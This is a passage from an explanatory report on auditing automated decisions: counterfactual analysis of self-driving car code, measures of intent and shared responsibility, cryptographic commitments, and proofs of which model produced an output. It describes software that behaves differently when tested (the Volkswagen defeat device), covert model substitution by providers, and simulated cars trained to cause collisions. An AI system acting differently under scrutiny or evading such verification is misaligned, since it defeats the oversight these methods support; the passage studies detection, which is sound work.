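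A second, hypothetical crash shows how the questions can build on each other when several machines are involved. A pedestrian crosses against the signal, and a truck hides the pedestrian from a self-driving car. A roadside system managing the junction mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. Moments later the car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late to avoid a collision. The investigator first asks whether the warning led the car to brake, and then whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, the roadside system's mistake made a difference. If both are no, the warning had little influence, and she would look for the fault in the car's own software. She can ask the same kind of question about the later moment, for example whether the car would have braked less sharply if its sensors had also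 reported a cyclist.

### Three cars that crash in the same way

To test the method, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the self-driving car in a simulator. They used Q-learning, which learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. All three cars run the same C code and differ only in the learned model that the code calls. The "standard" car was penalized heavily for crashing and rewarded for speed, and could move without the right of way if it was safe. The "impatient" car, which the tool paper's text calls "reckless", earned 2,000 points for finishing its route and lost nothing for a collision. The "pathological" car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. All three cause the crash at the junction. A fourth, "defensive" car, trained with another set of rewards, does not.

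The tool had access to the code and the logs but not to the simulator. The answers were as follows, with times averaged over ten runs on a workstation:

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program decide to move? | yes | yes | yes | about 4 s | 1 |
| Might it have stayed if the turn signal had been different? | yes | no | no | about 8 s | 3 |
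| Might it have stayed if the signal had been different, the other car had been anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5, or both? | yes | no | yes | 138–280 s | 19 |
| Might it have stayed if the signal had been different and a third car had been present? | yes | no | no | about 17 s | 3 |

The log already shows that the car moved, but the factual query establishes that it moved because of the program's decision, which rules out a brake failure, for example. The query about the turn signal then separates the standard car from the other two, and the query about position separates the impatient car from the pathological one. The pattern of answers is therefore different for each car, even though all three did the same thing in the crash.

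The evidence for the pathological explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The original question was whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. But the query that was run lets both the turn signal and the other car's position vary, so it includes every scenario from the turn-signal query. The standard car's "yes" in that row therefore follows from its "yes" in the row above. For the pathological car, "yes" means only that it stays put for at least one combination of signal and position. To find out whether it was waiting for a victim, the investigator would have to check the scenario the solver returned or narrow the query to the situation she has in mind.

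It also helped that the researchers had trained the cars themselves and knew which three explanations to tell apart. An investigator of a real crash would have to think of the explanations first, and a program trained for different reasons might give the same pattern of answers.

### How starting from the log keeps the number of paths small

An investigation after the fact can avoid most of the doubling of paths that makes it so difficult to verify a whole program in advance. The investigator keeps every input at its logged value except those they choose to vary, and the engine follows only the branches that the varied inputs can reach. If a program makes 30 independent yes-or-no checks and the logged values determine the results of 28, only four paths are left.

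The factual query fixes every input, so there is a single path and the query amounts to running the program again. Z3 took about four milliseconds, and symbolic execution took nearly all the remaining time. When the turn signal could take any of its three values, there were three paths. Including the third car, which was outside the junction and did not affect the decision, added no paths but made the formulas longer and roughly doubled the time.

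Letting the other car's position vary over an interval made the analysis much slower. A position is a floating-point number, the computer's approximation of a decimal fraction, and even a short interval contains an enormous number of them. The number of paths rose from 3 to 19, and the total time rose from about 8 seconds to between 138 and 280. Most of the increase came from symbolic execution, which went from 4 seconds to between 126 and 254. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a significant limitation in practice, because it is natural to ask about such ranges in systems that use machine learning.

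They also report that "would" and "might" queries took almost the same time, whereas in ordinary verification it is usually harder to prove something for all cases than to find one example. This is not very surprising, because the queries they compared, "would it always move?" and "might it ever not move?", both require a search for a scenario in which the car doesn't move. The times for the position queries also differ quite a lot. The pathological car took 166 seconds for the first question and 280 for the second, and the impatient car took 220 and 139. Most of the difference arose during symbolic execution, which works from the same scenario constraints for both questions, so the wording is probably not the reason. The short times for the other queries are better explained by how few possibilities they leave open.

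The proof that the impatient car moves whatever the turn signal's value applies only to one junction at one moment, with everything else as logged. To show that the car always ignores turn signals, the investigator would have to let many more inputs vary, and the number of paths would grow again. Judson and colleagues mention the alternative of computing a single formula for all possible runs in advance and reusing it for every query. That would avoid repeating the symbolic execution but give the solver a harder problem each time. They name VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing systems that contain AI, as one of the closest alternatives to their own. It can handle larger systems but gives up some of the formal guarantees.

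### A health-risk program with the wrong units

The second case study has nothing to do with vehicles. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, to classify people's risk of diabetes. They used the Pima Indians dataset, a standard example in research on counterfactual explanations. One of the inputs to the tree is the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A C program calculates it and passes it on:

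`bmi = data[6] / pow(data[5], 2)`

This line is correct if the weight and height are metric, but the surrounding system supplies pounds and inches, so the result is about 700 times too small. For a person who weighs 250 pounds and is 65 inches tall, the program calculates a BMI of 0.06 instead of about 42. In the case studied, the program classified a high-risk person as low risk.

It is hard to say which component is wrong, because the error lies in how they fit together. The tree handles the BMI it receives correctly, and the program does what its author intended with metric data. Most methods for generating counterfactual explanations analyze only the model. Such a method might report that this person would have been high risk with a BMI above some threshold. That is true of the tree but doesn't explain the error, because her real BMI is already above the threshold. An analysis of the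 whole program starts from the weight and height entered, so the solver also analyzes the faulty calculation.

Judson and colleagues first confirmed, with a query that took 0.8 seconds, that the program had classified the person as low risk. They then asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk classification with everything else unchanged. The answer was yes, which took 4 seconds and two paths to establish. They conclude that the weight was a cause of the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to it.

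The first conclusion follows from the answers, but the second needs more evidence. A program with the right units would also classify this person as high risk at some weight, so an investigator would expect a "yes" either way. The weight that the solver returns is more informative. If the tree's threshold were a BMI of 30, the person in the example above would have to weigh more than 126,000 pounds to exceed it, which would suggest a unit error. The investigator could also limit the weight to between 80 and 500 pounds. If the solver then proved that no weight in that range leads to a high-risk result, she would know that this person's weight has effectively no influence on the classification. To confirm the cause, she could enter the same person's measurements in metric units and see whether the classification changes.

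### What the answers depend on

The controller has to hand over the program, and the investigator has to trust that it is the version that made the decision and that the log is genuine. Establishing either point requires techniques other than this tool. The program also has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. A program that draws random numbers would need a different kind of symbolic execution, which researchers are still developing. The investigator has to choose a reasonable time window for the decision.

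The proofs that the query formulas are correct also assume that Π describes exactly what the program can do. If the engine misinterprets an instruction or leaves out a path, the solver will produce valid proofs about a program that differs from the one under investigation.

The tool does not model the outside world, so once the scenario is set, the readings from outside stay fixed while the program makes its decision. Judson and colleagues chose this design because they want to know what the program would have tried to do, and what happens next also depends on other drivers and on luck. It spares the parties an argument about whose traffic simulation to use. But the tool can prove only that a car would have braked, not that braking would have prevented the crash. A claimant who has to show that a defect caused her injury would still need a simulation or an accident reconstruction.

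The programs in both case studies were small. The published version of soid works with C and C++, although engineers can connect engines for other languages. Judson and colleagues designed the web interface for people without technical training, but they do not report testing it with lawyers or regulators. Both harms were simulated, and the driving logs came from a simulator rather than a real vehicle. Judson's website lists publications up to 2025 but no later paper on soid.

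The largest gap is deep neural networks, which many modern systems use to make decisions. Both papers leave them to future work and suggest handing them to solvers built for neural networks. Those solvers usually analyse a network as a mathematical object, but an investigator examining the program as it ran also needs to account for rounding in its floating-point arithmetic. A separate literature addresses this problem, including *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The position query gives an idea of the difficulty, since freeing just one floating-point input in a small program made the analysis around 18 to 36 times slower.

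## Can formal analysis show intent or assign responsibility?

An investigation with soid produces proved statements about what a program did and what it would have done in other circumstances. A court judging a harm usually wants to know more, such as whether anyone intended it and how much each party contributed. Researchers have tried to define intent and responsibility precisely enough for software to compute them. The calculations can be exact, but people must choose the definitions and models behind them.

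### Why the law asks about purpose

Suppose three drivers each hit a pedestrian and cause the same injury. The law usually treats a driver who aimed at the pedestrian more harshly than one who recklessly ignored an obvious risk, and a driver who took reasonable care may face no penalty. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". They add that intent carries different weight in criminal and civil law, but almost always matters and often increases liability.

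Courts cannot observe a person's thoughts, so they infer purpose from the facts. Judson and colleagues propose treating programs the same way. On this functional view of intent, an investigator asks whether the program's behaviour, in the real situation and in hypothetical ones, is consistent with pursuing the harm. The questions about the three simulated cars were meant to test this.

Judson and colleagues don't claim that a program has mental states. They compare today's systems to "fancy toasters" that stand in for a controller, who is responsible for the harm. The finding would be that the controller released a system that acted as if it were trying to cause harm.

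But the controller's intent may differ from what the program's behaviour suggests. The simulated "impatient" car lost no points for collisions during training. A developer who forgot the collision penalty and one who left it out on purpose would produce the same program, so analysing the program cannot show which happened. Investigators would need documents and witnesses, as in the Uber crash.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a car that misreads 30 km/h speed signs as 80. It drives at 80 in slow zones, which looks like deliberate speeding, although the car is following the limit it detected. Cano Córdoba argues that for other road users the flaw is "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it is weak evidence that the maker wanted it to speed. An investigator with access to the code could check whether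 the car would still have driven at 80 if the sign-reading component had reported 30. If not, the fault probably lies in that component.

### The scope of agency and the intention quotient

Some older AI programs stored their goals explicitly, so an investigator could read an intention from the code. Learned models usually don't, so Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards bringing about an event.

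They model the system and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available to the system, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For a given state and an event such as a collision, a tool called a probabilistic model checker computes three probabilities:

- P_max, the highest probability of the event that any policy can achieve
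- P_min, the lowest
- P_π, the probability under the system's own policy, π

The scope of agency, σ, is the gap between the highest and the lowest. The intention quotient, ρ, is where the system's own policy falls in that gap:

σ = P_max − P_min

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose that the most careful policy would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.05, the most dangerous with probability 0.85, and the car's own policy with probability 0.77. Then:

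σ = 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8

ρ = (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.8 = 0.9

The car had a lot of influence over the outcome, and its policy was close to the worst possible. On sheet ice, the range might be only 0.75 to 0.78. The same 0.77 would then give a quotient of about 0.67, but that quotient would be weak evidence because, with a scope of 0.03, even perfect driving would hardly have helped.

For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scopes and the quotients, giving quotients more weight in states where the scope is large. In their experiments, if the average scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They don't require a quotient of 1, because a system may pursue a harmful goal imperfectly, for example when it also has other goals.

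Cano Córdoba suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, so that they would be higher in a criminal case than in a civil one. However, a standard of proof sets how sure the court must be, whereas the quotient measures how close a policy comes to maximising the harm. A quotient of 0.9 does not mean a 90% probability of intent, and a court could be certain that a car's quotient is 0.6.

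### A pedestrian behind a parked truck

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated accident. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a slippery road, a parked truck blocks its view, and the car hits a pedestrian. The model has about 120,000 states. They compared the car only with policies that keep the car moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never drives would be an unrealistic standard of care.

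For the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low for a conclusion. The software then generated variations of the accident in batches of five, changing how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 20 variations added, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope was 0.50, just enough to find intent. The analysis took a little over five minutes.

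They also compared three drivers in the same scenario:

| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intent |

The second driver is designed to be reckless, and Cano Córdoba suggests that a middling quotient can indicate recklessness or negligence. But even after 100 scenarios, the method returns "not enough evidence" for this driver, the same result as for a car that had no real influence on the outcome. A court would need to see the numbers to tell the two cases apart.

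The thesis explains that the accident and the first driver were handmade and the thresholds arbitrary. The experiment therefore shows that the measure can recover an intention the researchers built in. Cano Córdoba notes that a fuller validation would compare the results with people's judgements of the drivers. The software stops adding scenarios as soon as it can reach a conclusion, which makes a conclusion more likely than if the number of scenarios were fixed in advance.

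Most of the evidence against the first driver comes from situations in which it had more control than in the accident. In the accident, the best and worst policies differed by only 18 percentage points on average. There can therefore be strong evidence of intent even when the car had little influence on the crash under investigation.

All these figures depend on a trusted model of the environment, including how pedestrians behave and how well tyres grip a wet road, and the parties in a court case would probably dispute both. Even small errors in the model can matter. The published definition of a collision covers any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other along the street *or* across it, which, taken literally, would count a pedestrian 40 metres straight ahead as hit. The "or" is probably a slip for "and", but someone has to check such details. The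 method also requires the car's policy in a form that fits the model, so a neural network would first have to be translated.

### A refusal with two sufficient grounds

A system can cause harm without anything resembling intent. A common legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. One version of the benefit program refuses anyone whose income exceeds 1,500 or whose risk score exceeds 0.7. It refuses an applicant with 30 months of residence, an income of 1,800 and a score of 0.8. Lowering her income or her score alone would not have changed the result, because the other would still have exceeded its limit. Under the test, then, neither ground caused the refusal, which is absurd because there was no other ground.

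To deal with such cases, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, describe the basic idea as finding a minimal set of things that would have to change to avoid the outcome. A solver can find this set for the refusal with three queries. It returns *unsat* if only the income or only the score may change, and *sat* if both may change, so the minimal set contains both grounds. In this approach, something's degree of responsibility is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such set containing it, so each ground gets 1/2.

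Another solution, the NESS test, comes from legal scholarship. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the test for software. Under this test, the high income and the high score both count as causes, because each was sufficient for a refusal by itself.

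The answer can also depend on how the program works internally. Suppose the code checks the income first and reads the score only if the income is within the limit. Every applicant gets the same outcome as before, so no query about inputs and outcomes can distinguish the two versions. But this version never read the applicant's score, so it seems wrong to call the score a cause. Halpern and Pearl's theory can match this intuition if the analyst's model includes whether the score check ran. If the analyst holds the score check fixed as not run, a lower income alone would have prevented the refusal, so the income is the cause.

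### Dividing responsibility among several agents

The 1/n rule considers only the smallest set. Baier and colleagues point out that it can therefore give more responsibility to something that matters in one small combination than to something that matters in hundreds of slightly larger ones. Like Mu and Najib, they instead use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group of the others.

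Mu and Najib give the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 fails with probability 0.6. In fact neither brakes, and they crash. For each group of cars, the method calculates the probability v of a crash if that group acts as it did and the other cars do their best to prevent one:

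- v(both) = 1
- v(car 1) = 0.6, because car 2 brakes and may fail to stop
- v(car 2) = 0.2, because car 1 brakes and may fail to stop
- v(neither) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Each car's share is the average of what it adds to the empty group and what it adds to the other car:

Car 1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Car 2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for it.

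Car 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. That could be unfair if car 2 slides only because its owner left worn tyres on it. If car 2 had good tyres and a failure probability of 0.2, each car's share would be 0.48. The worn tyres halve car 2's share and increase car 1's. The analyst would have to include the choice of tyres as an action in the model to correct this.

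The shares also depend on how someone describes the harm. An agent's share of an avoidable outcome can fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, although Mu and Najib state that it cannot. Suppose a single car drives on and is certain to crash, whereas braking would have prevented the crash but made the car late half the time. Its share is 1 − 0 = 1 for "a crash" but 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "a crash or a late arrival", so a defendant would benefit from the broader description.

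Computing exact shares of responsibility takes much longer as the number of agents grows. Two cars form four groups, counting the empty one, and each additional agent doubles that number. Mu and Najib prove that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but their algorithm still goes through the groups one by one. *MACIE* (2025) uses a random sample of groups instead, which is faster but gives only an estimate.

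Baier and colleagues study the related problem of finding which states in a system's model are responsible for a given failure. The difficulty depends on what the analyst assumes about states that were not involved in the failure. Under the assumption that they would have helped to prevent it, there are fast algorithms for simple requirements, such as never reaching a bad state. Under the assumption that they would have worked against prevention, computing a state's share of responsibility is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In practice, often only a few states are responsible. Their tool starts with large groups of states and splits only the groups that could be responsible, which can make the analysis of large models several orders of magnitude faster.

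### Causing, intending and being answerable

A proof can settle a question of causation once people have agreed on a model and a test. Suppose the applicant's risk score was too high because of a data error. The error did not cause the refusal under the "but for" test, because her income would have led to one anyway, but it did cause the refusal under the NESS test. A solver can prove the facts behind both answers, but a court has to decide which test applies.

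A proof can establish how the program behaves across a family of situations, but reviewers need other evidence to judge whether that behaviour shows a purpose and whether the purpose was the controller's.

Law and institutions determine who is answerable. A public agency may have to answer for a contractor's mistake that it did not intend and could not have prevented. Cano Córdoba mentions "responsibility voids", where a group should be held accountable for an outcome that none of its members intended. This could happen if one company supplies a risk score, another chooses the cut-off and an agency sends the refusals. Computed shares of responsibility don't determine who owes the applicant an explanation or compensation, and Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. A legislature could require companies to pay compensation in proportion to their shares, but it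 would first have to decide what belongs in the model, including whether fitting worn tyres counts as an action.

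## How can a reviewer know that the program examined is the one that made the decision?

A proof about a program is useless as evidence if a different program made the decision. After a decision causes harm, the controller could give the reviewer a corrected version of the program, or send an old one by mistake.

Examining the right program can still mislead a reviewer if the program behaves differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

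Symbolic execution can expose a defeat device because it explores the code that runs on the road as well as the code that runs during a test. This works only if the company supplies the code that its cars run. The code examined can also differ from the code in use without any plan to deceive. Many US jurisdictions require certification of voting software, but Kroll and colleagues note that updated, uncertified versions have often replaced the certified ones because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

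### Committing to a program in advance

Kroll and colleagues propose that controllers use a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a sealed document in safe keeping. The benefits agency feeds its program P and a secret random key k into a public function and publishes the short string that comes out:

A = Commit(P, k)

In practice, nobody can work out P from A, or find a different program and key that give the same A. If a court later orders the agency to reveal P and k, anyone can recompute A and compare it with the published string. If the agency had changed the income limit from 1,500 to 1,400 after publishing A, the two strings would differ.

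A commitment alone doesn't show that the agency applied the sealed program to a particular person. The agency might also have sealed a meaningless file. For each decision, it therefore adds a commitment B to the inputs x, a commitment C to the outcome d, and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces anyone, without revealing anything else, that the agency knows a program P, inputs x and an outcome d that match A, B and C, and that P(x) = d.

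An applicant can check that commitment A in her proof is the published one and matches the one in other people's proofs. If the agency gives her the keys to commitments B and C, she can also confirm that they contain the income she reported and the decision she received. The agency can also rerun the program with her gender changed and prove that the result stays the same. If the agency refuses to open a commitment when a court demands it, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about the contents.

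### Turning a decision into equations

To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the agency has to translate the program into equations. For example, an income i exceeds 1,500 if i − 1501 is zero or more, which is the case if it can be written in binary digits:

i − 1501 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2¹⁹b₁₉, with bⱼ(1 − bⱼ) = 0 for every j

The second equation forces each digit to be 0 or 1. For an income of 1,800, the left side is 299, which is 256 + 32 + 8 + 2 + 1. For an income of 1,400, it is −101, which no choice of digits can produce.

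The agency then encodes all the intermediate values of the run as polynomials, commits to them and reveals their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and the points come from a set of 2¹²⁴ numbers, a single attempt to cheat succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The agency cannot pick convenient points, because a fixed function computes them from its earlier commitments. The agency masks the values with random numbers to keep the program and inputs secret.

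A mistake in the equations can make a false statement provable. Proof systems usually calculate modulo a large prime p, so −101 becomes p − 101. If the equation above allowed enough digits, p − 101 would have a valid expansion and the agency could "prove" that 1,400 exceeds 1,500. To prevent this, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, bounds every quantity and proves that none of the equations can wrap round.

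### A visa lottery that outsiders can check

Random choices make cheating easier, because an official who dislikes a result can rerun the program until a favourite wins. Insiders have rigged lotteries. A US court convicted an employee of an association of state lotteries who had installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets.

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order and takes a calculated number from the top of each list. The software takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw. The 2012 lottery at first gave incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may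 face reprisals from people who think they secretly helped the US government. But the Department can't publish the entries, because applicants don't want others to know they even applied.

In the redesigned lottery, the software computes all its random values from one recorded number, the seed. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the Department publishes commitments to the software and to a secret random number of its own.
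2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all the entries.
3. A public ceremony produces a second random number, and the Department combines the two into the seed.
4. The software computes each applicant's place from the seed and something unique to the application.
5. The Department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, entries and secret number produce this result.

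Suppose the Department commits to 7, the ceremony produces 5, and the seed is the last digit of the sum, 2. Neither side could aim for a 2, because the Department chose its 7 before the ceremony and the people running the ceremony didn't know about the 7. The seed is random if either number is, unless the two sides collude. Linking each place to the application also prevents officials from changing the result by processing people in a different order.

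The proof shows that the same committed software ranked everyone and selected the announced winners. It does not show that the software follows the visa statute, so an auditor has to open the commitment and check the code for that, perhaps with formal verification. The Department could also invent applicants and give their winning places to whomever it likes. Kroll and colleagues say that this is harder to rule out and point to methods from secure voting. A benefits agency has a similar problem with false inputs. If it commits to an annual income where the program expects a monthly one, it can still prove that the program correctly computed the refusal from that figure.

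An investigator who wants to ask counterfactual questions needs more than the proof for one decision. Many programs would refuse an applicant with an income of 1,800, and the proof shows only that the committed program is one of them. But if the agency committed to that program before seeing any applications, and all the agency's other decisions match it, the investigator has good reason to treat it as the rule that was in force.

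### From source code to the running machine

People usually analyse source code, but many computers run a binary file that a compiler produces from it. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An auditor can then compile the code she analysed and compare the result with the file in the car or on the server. She still has to trust that the machine ran that file. Some hardware can sign a record of the code it loaded, but then she has to trust the hardware.

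She also needs a genuine log. In a common tamper-evident design, a function H computes a short fingerprint h for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing a log entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the controller sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every evening, it can't secretly rewrite what it logged on earlier days. But the regulator can't tell from the fingerprints whether an entry was false from the start or an event was never recorded.

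Kroll's *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs made of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so the public can check their integrity without reading the contents. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed such a system for electronic surveillance in the United States, where courts often seal the cases and forbid companies to inform the users concerned. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove that these are consistent. They could also jointly compute overall statistics without sharing their records with each other. Frankle and colleagues found that the methods run efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary.

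### Proving which model gave an answer

A controller can also commit to the weights of a learned model (the numbers fitted in training) and prove that an output came from them. Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* that a provider may secretly run a smaller model to cut costs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that users cannot reliably detect a substitution from the answers alone. A lender that buys risk scores from another company has the same problem.

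The table compares four systems. The time for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the other figures come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 22 s on a CPU | yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | no |
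| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token) | about 111 tokens a second, in batches | yes |

Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token (a word or part of a word) than zkLLM, a system from 2024. The two ran on different hardware, so their speeds are not directly comparable, but proving has clearly become much faster. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. For FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Both Sable and FlashProve use powerful graphics processors. On an ordinary CPU, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured only 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion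 parameters.

Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model rather than the original, so the provider has to serve that version too. They use whole numbers because language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, and its results can change slightly with the number of requests the server handles together. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token is the same in Sable's version and the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of other models scored within two points of the originals. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a design that works with ordinary floating-point serving.

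By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete one. A letter could therefore lose its last sentence, about the right to appeal, without the check failing. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops. But its proofs leak a little information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model. For now, Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

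Spot checks take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveal a small sample. For the model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proving only a sample of a model's layers and reports one test on a model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose one spot check has a 5% chance of exposing a substituted model. A regulator who makes 100 independent checks then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, chance of catching a lender that always substitutes, while an applicant who can check only a single refusal has a 5% chance.

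Controllers can also prove that a secret model is fair by some chosen measure. *FairZK* (2025) calculates such a measure from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, and produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) certifies a committed model on a set of example cases, and an auditor can then check proofs that later decisions came from the same model. Commitments prevent a provider from switching models after an audit, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a certificate based on data the provider already knew may not hold for new cases.

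### Secret code in court

When prosecutors rely on a program's output, as they did in the British Post Office's Horizon cases, the defendant may want to examine the code. Vendors often object that it is a trade secret. American courts have disagreed about whether the defence can examine the code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. A California appeals court let the program's maker keep the code secret in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker to give the defence access under a protective order.

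Access to a program's code can reveal faults that ordinary use does not. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's forensic laboratory to give the defence the code of its own DNA program. ProPublica reported in 2017 that a defence expert had found the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice.

A published commitment would stop a vendor from secretly repairing the code before handing it over, but it would not decide who gets access. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the program produced this result from this sample without revealing the code, but the defence would still want to know whether the result is reliable.

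In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose that defence lawyers test the software themselves. In "robust adversarial testing", the defence chooses conditions that resemble the case, such as DNA mixtures from the same number of people, and looks for inputs on which the software does badly, because a good average error rate can hide poor results on difficult samples. The defence chooses a range of conditions much as an investigator using soid chooses a family of scenarios, but it can test only some of the cases in that range. The paper also discusses institutional barriers in the US criminal justice system that could keep defence lawyers from using the method.

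### Records that change people's behaviour

All these methods need records, and people may act differently when they know someone will check them. This will affect many workplaces, because the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Record-keeping had changed their organisation, according to 58 respondents, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces, so the survey can't show how common such behaviour is in benefits agencies.

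A tamper-evident log would expose those bulk changes if it recorded every edit, but it would not expose a false first entry. Suppose caseworkers have to write a report on every applicant the benefit program refers to them, and auditors count the overdue reports. To avoid another report, a caseworker who has fallen behind could enter 12 months of residence for someone who has only 8. The program would grant the benefit, the log would be intact, and the agency could still prove that it had applied the committed program correctly.

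## How can a program that applies the law be checked against the law?

An agency can prove that it ran the same committed program on every case even if that program misapplies the law. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare the code with the statute. Governments have made costly mistakes even where much of the law describes a calculation, as it does for taxes and benefits. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) mentions a three-cent pay cheque from the French military's payroll system, and nearly a million Americans who got the wrong Covid relief payment, or none, because the tax authority had implemented the rules incorrectly.

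### A rule and its scattered exceptions

Section 121 of the US tax code lets people sell their home without paying tax on the profit. Under the general rule in paragraph (a), the seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the tax-free profit to $250,000, and (b)(2) raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. Paragraph (b)(3) withdraws the whole benefit from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Under (b)(4), some widowed sellers get the higher limit, but only if the couple met the conditions of (b)(2) just before the spouse's death.

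Programmers usually work in the opposite order. In a chain of if-statements, the first match wins, so the special cases have to come before the general one. To code Section 121 this way, a programmer has to rearrange it, which makes it hard to tell which lines implement which paragraph. This is a problem whenever the legislature amends a paragraph.

The way agencies organise the work further separates the code from the law. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a French administration, where the lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language. The programmers write code from the specification, often without looking at the statute. When the specification is unclear, they spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

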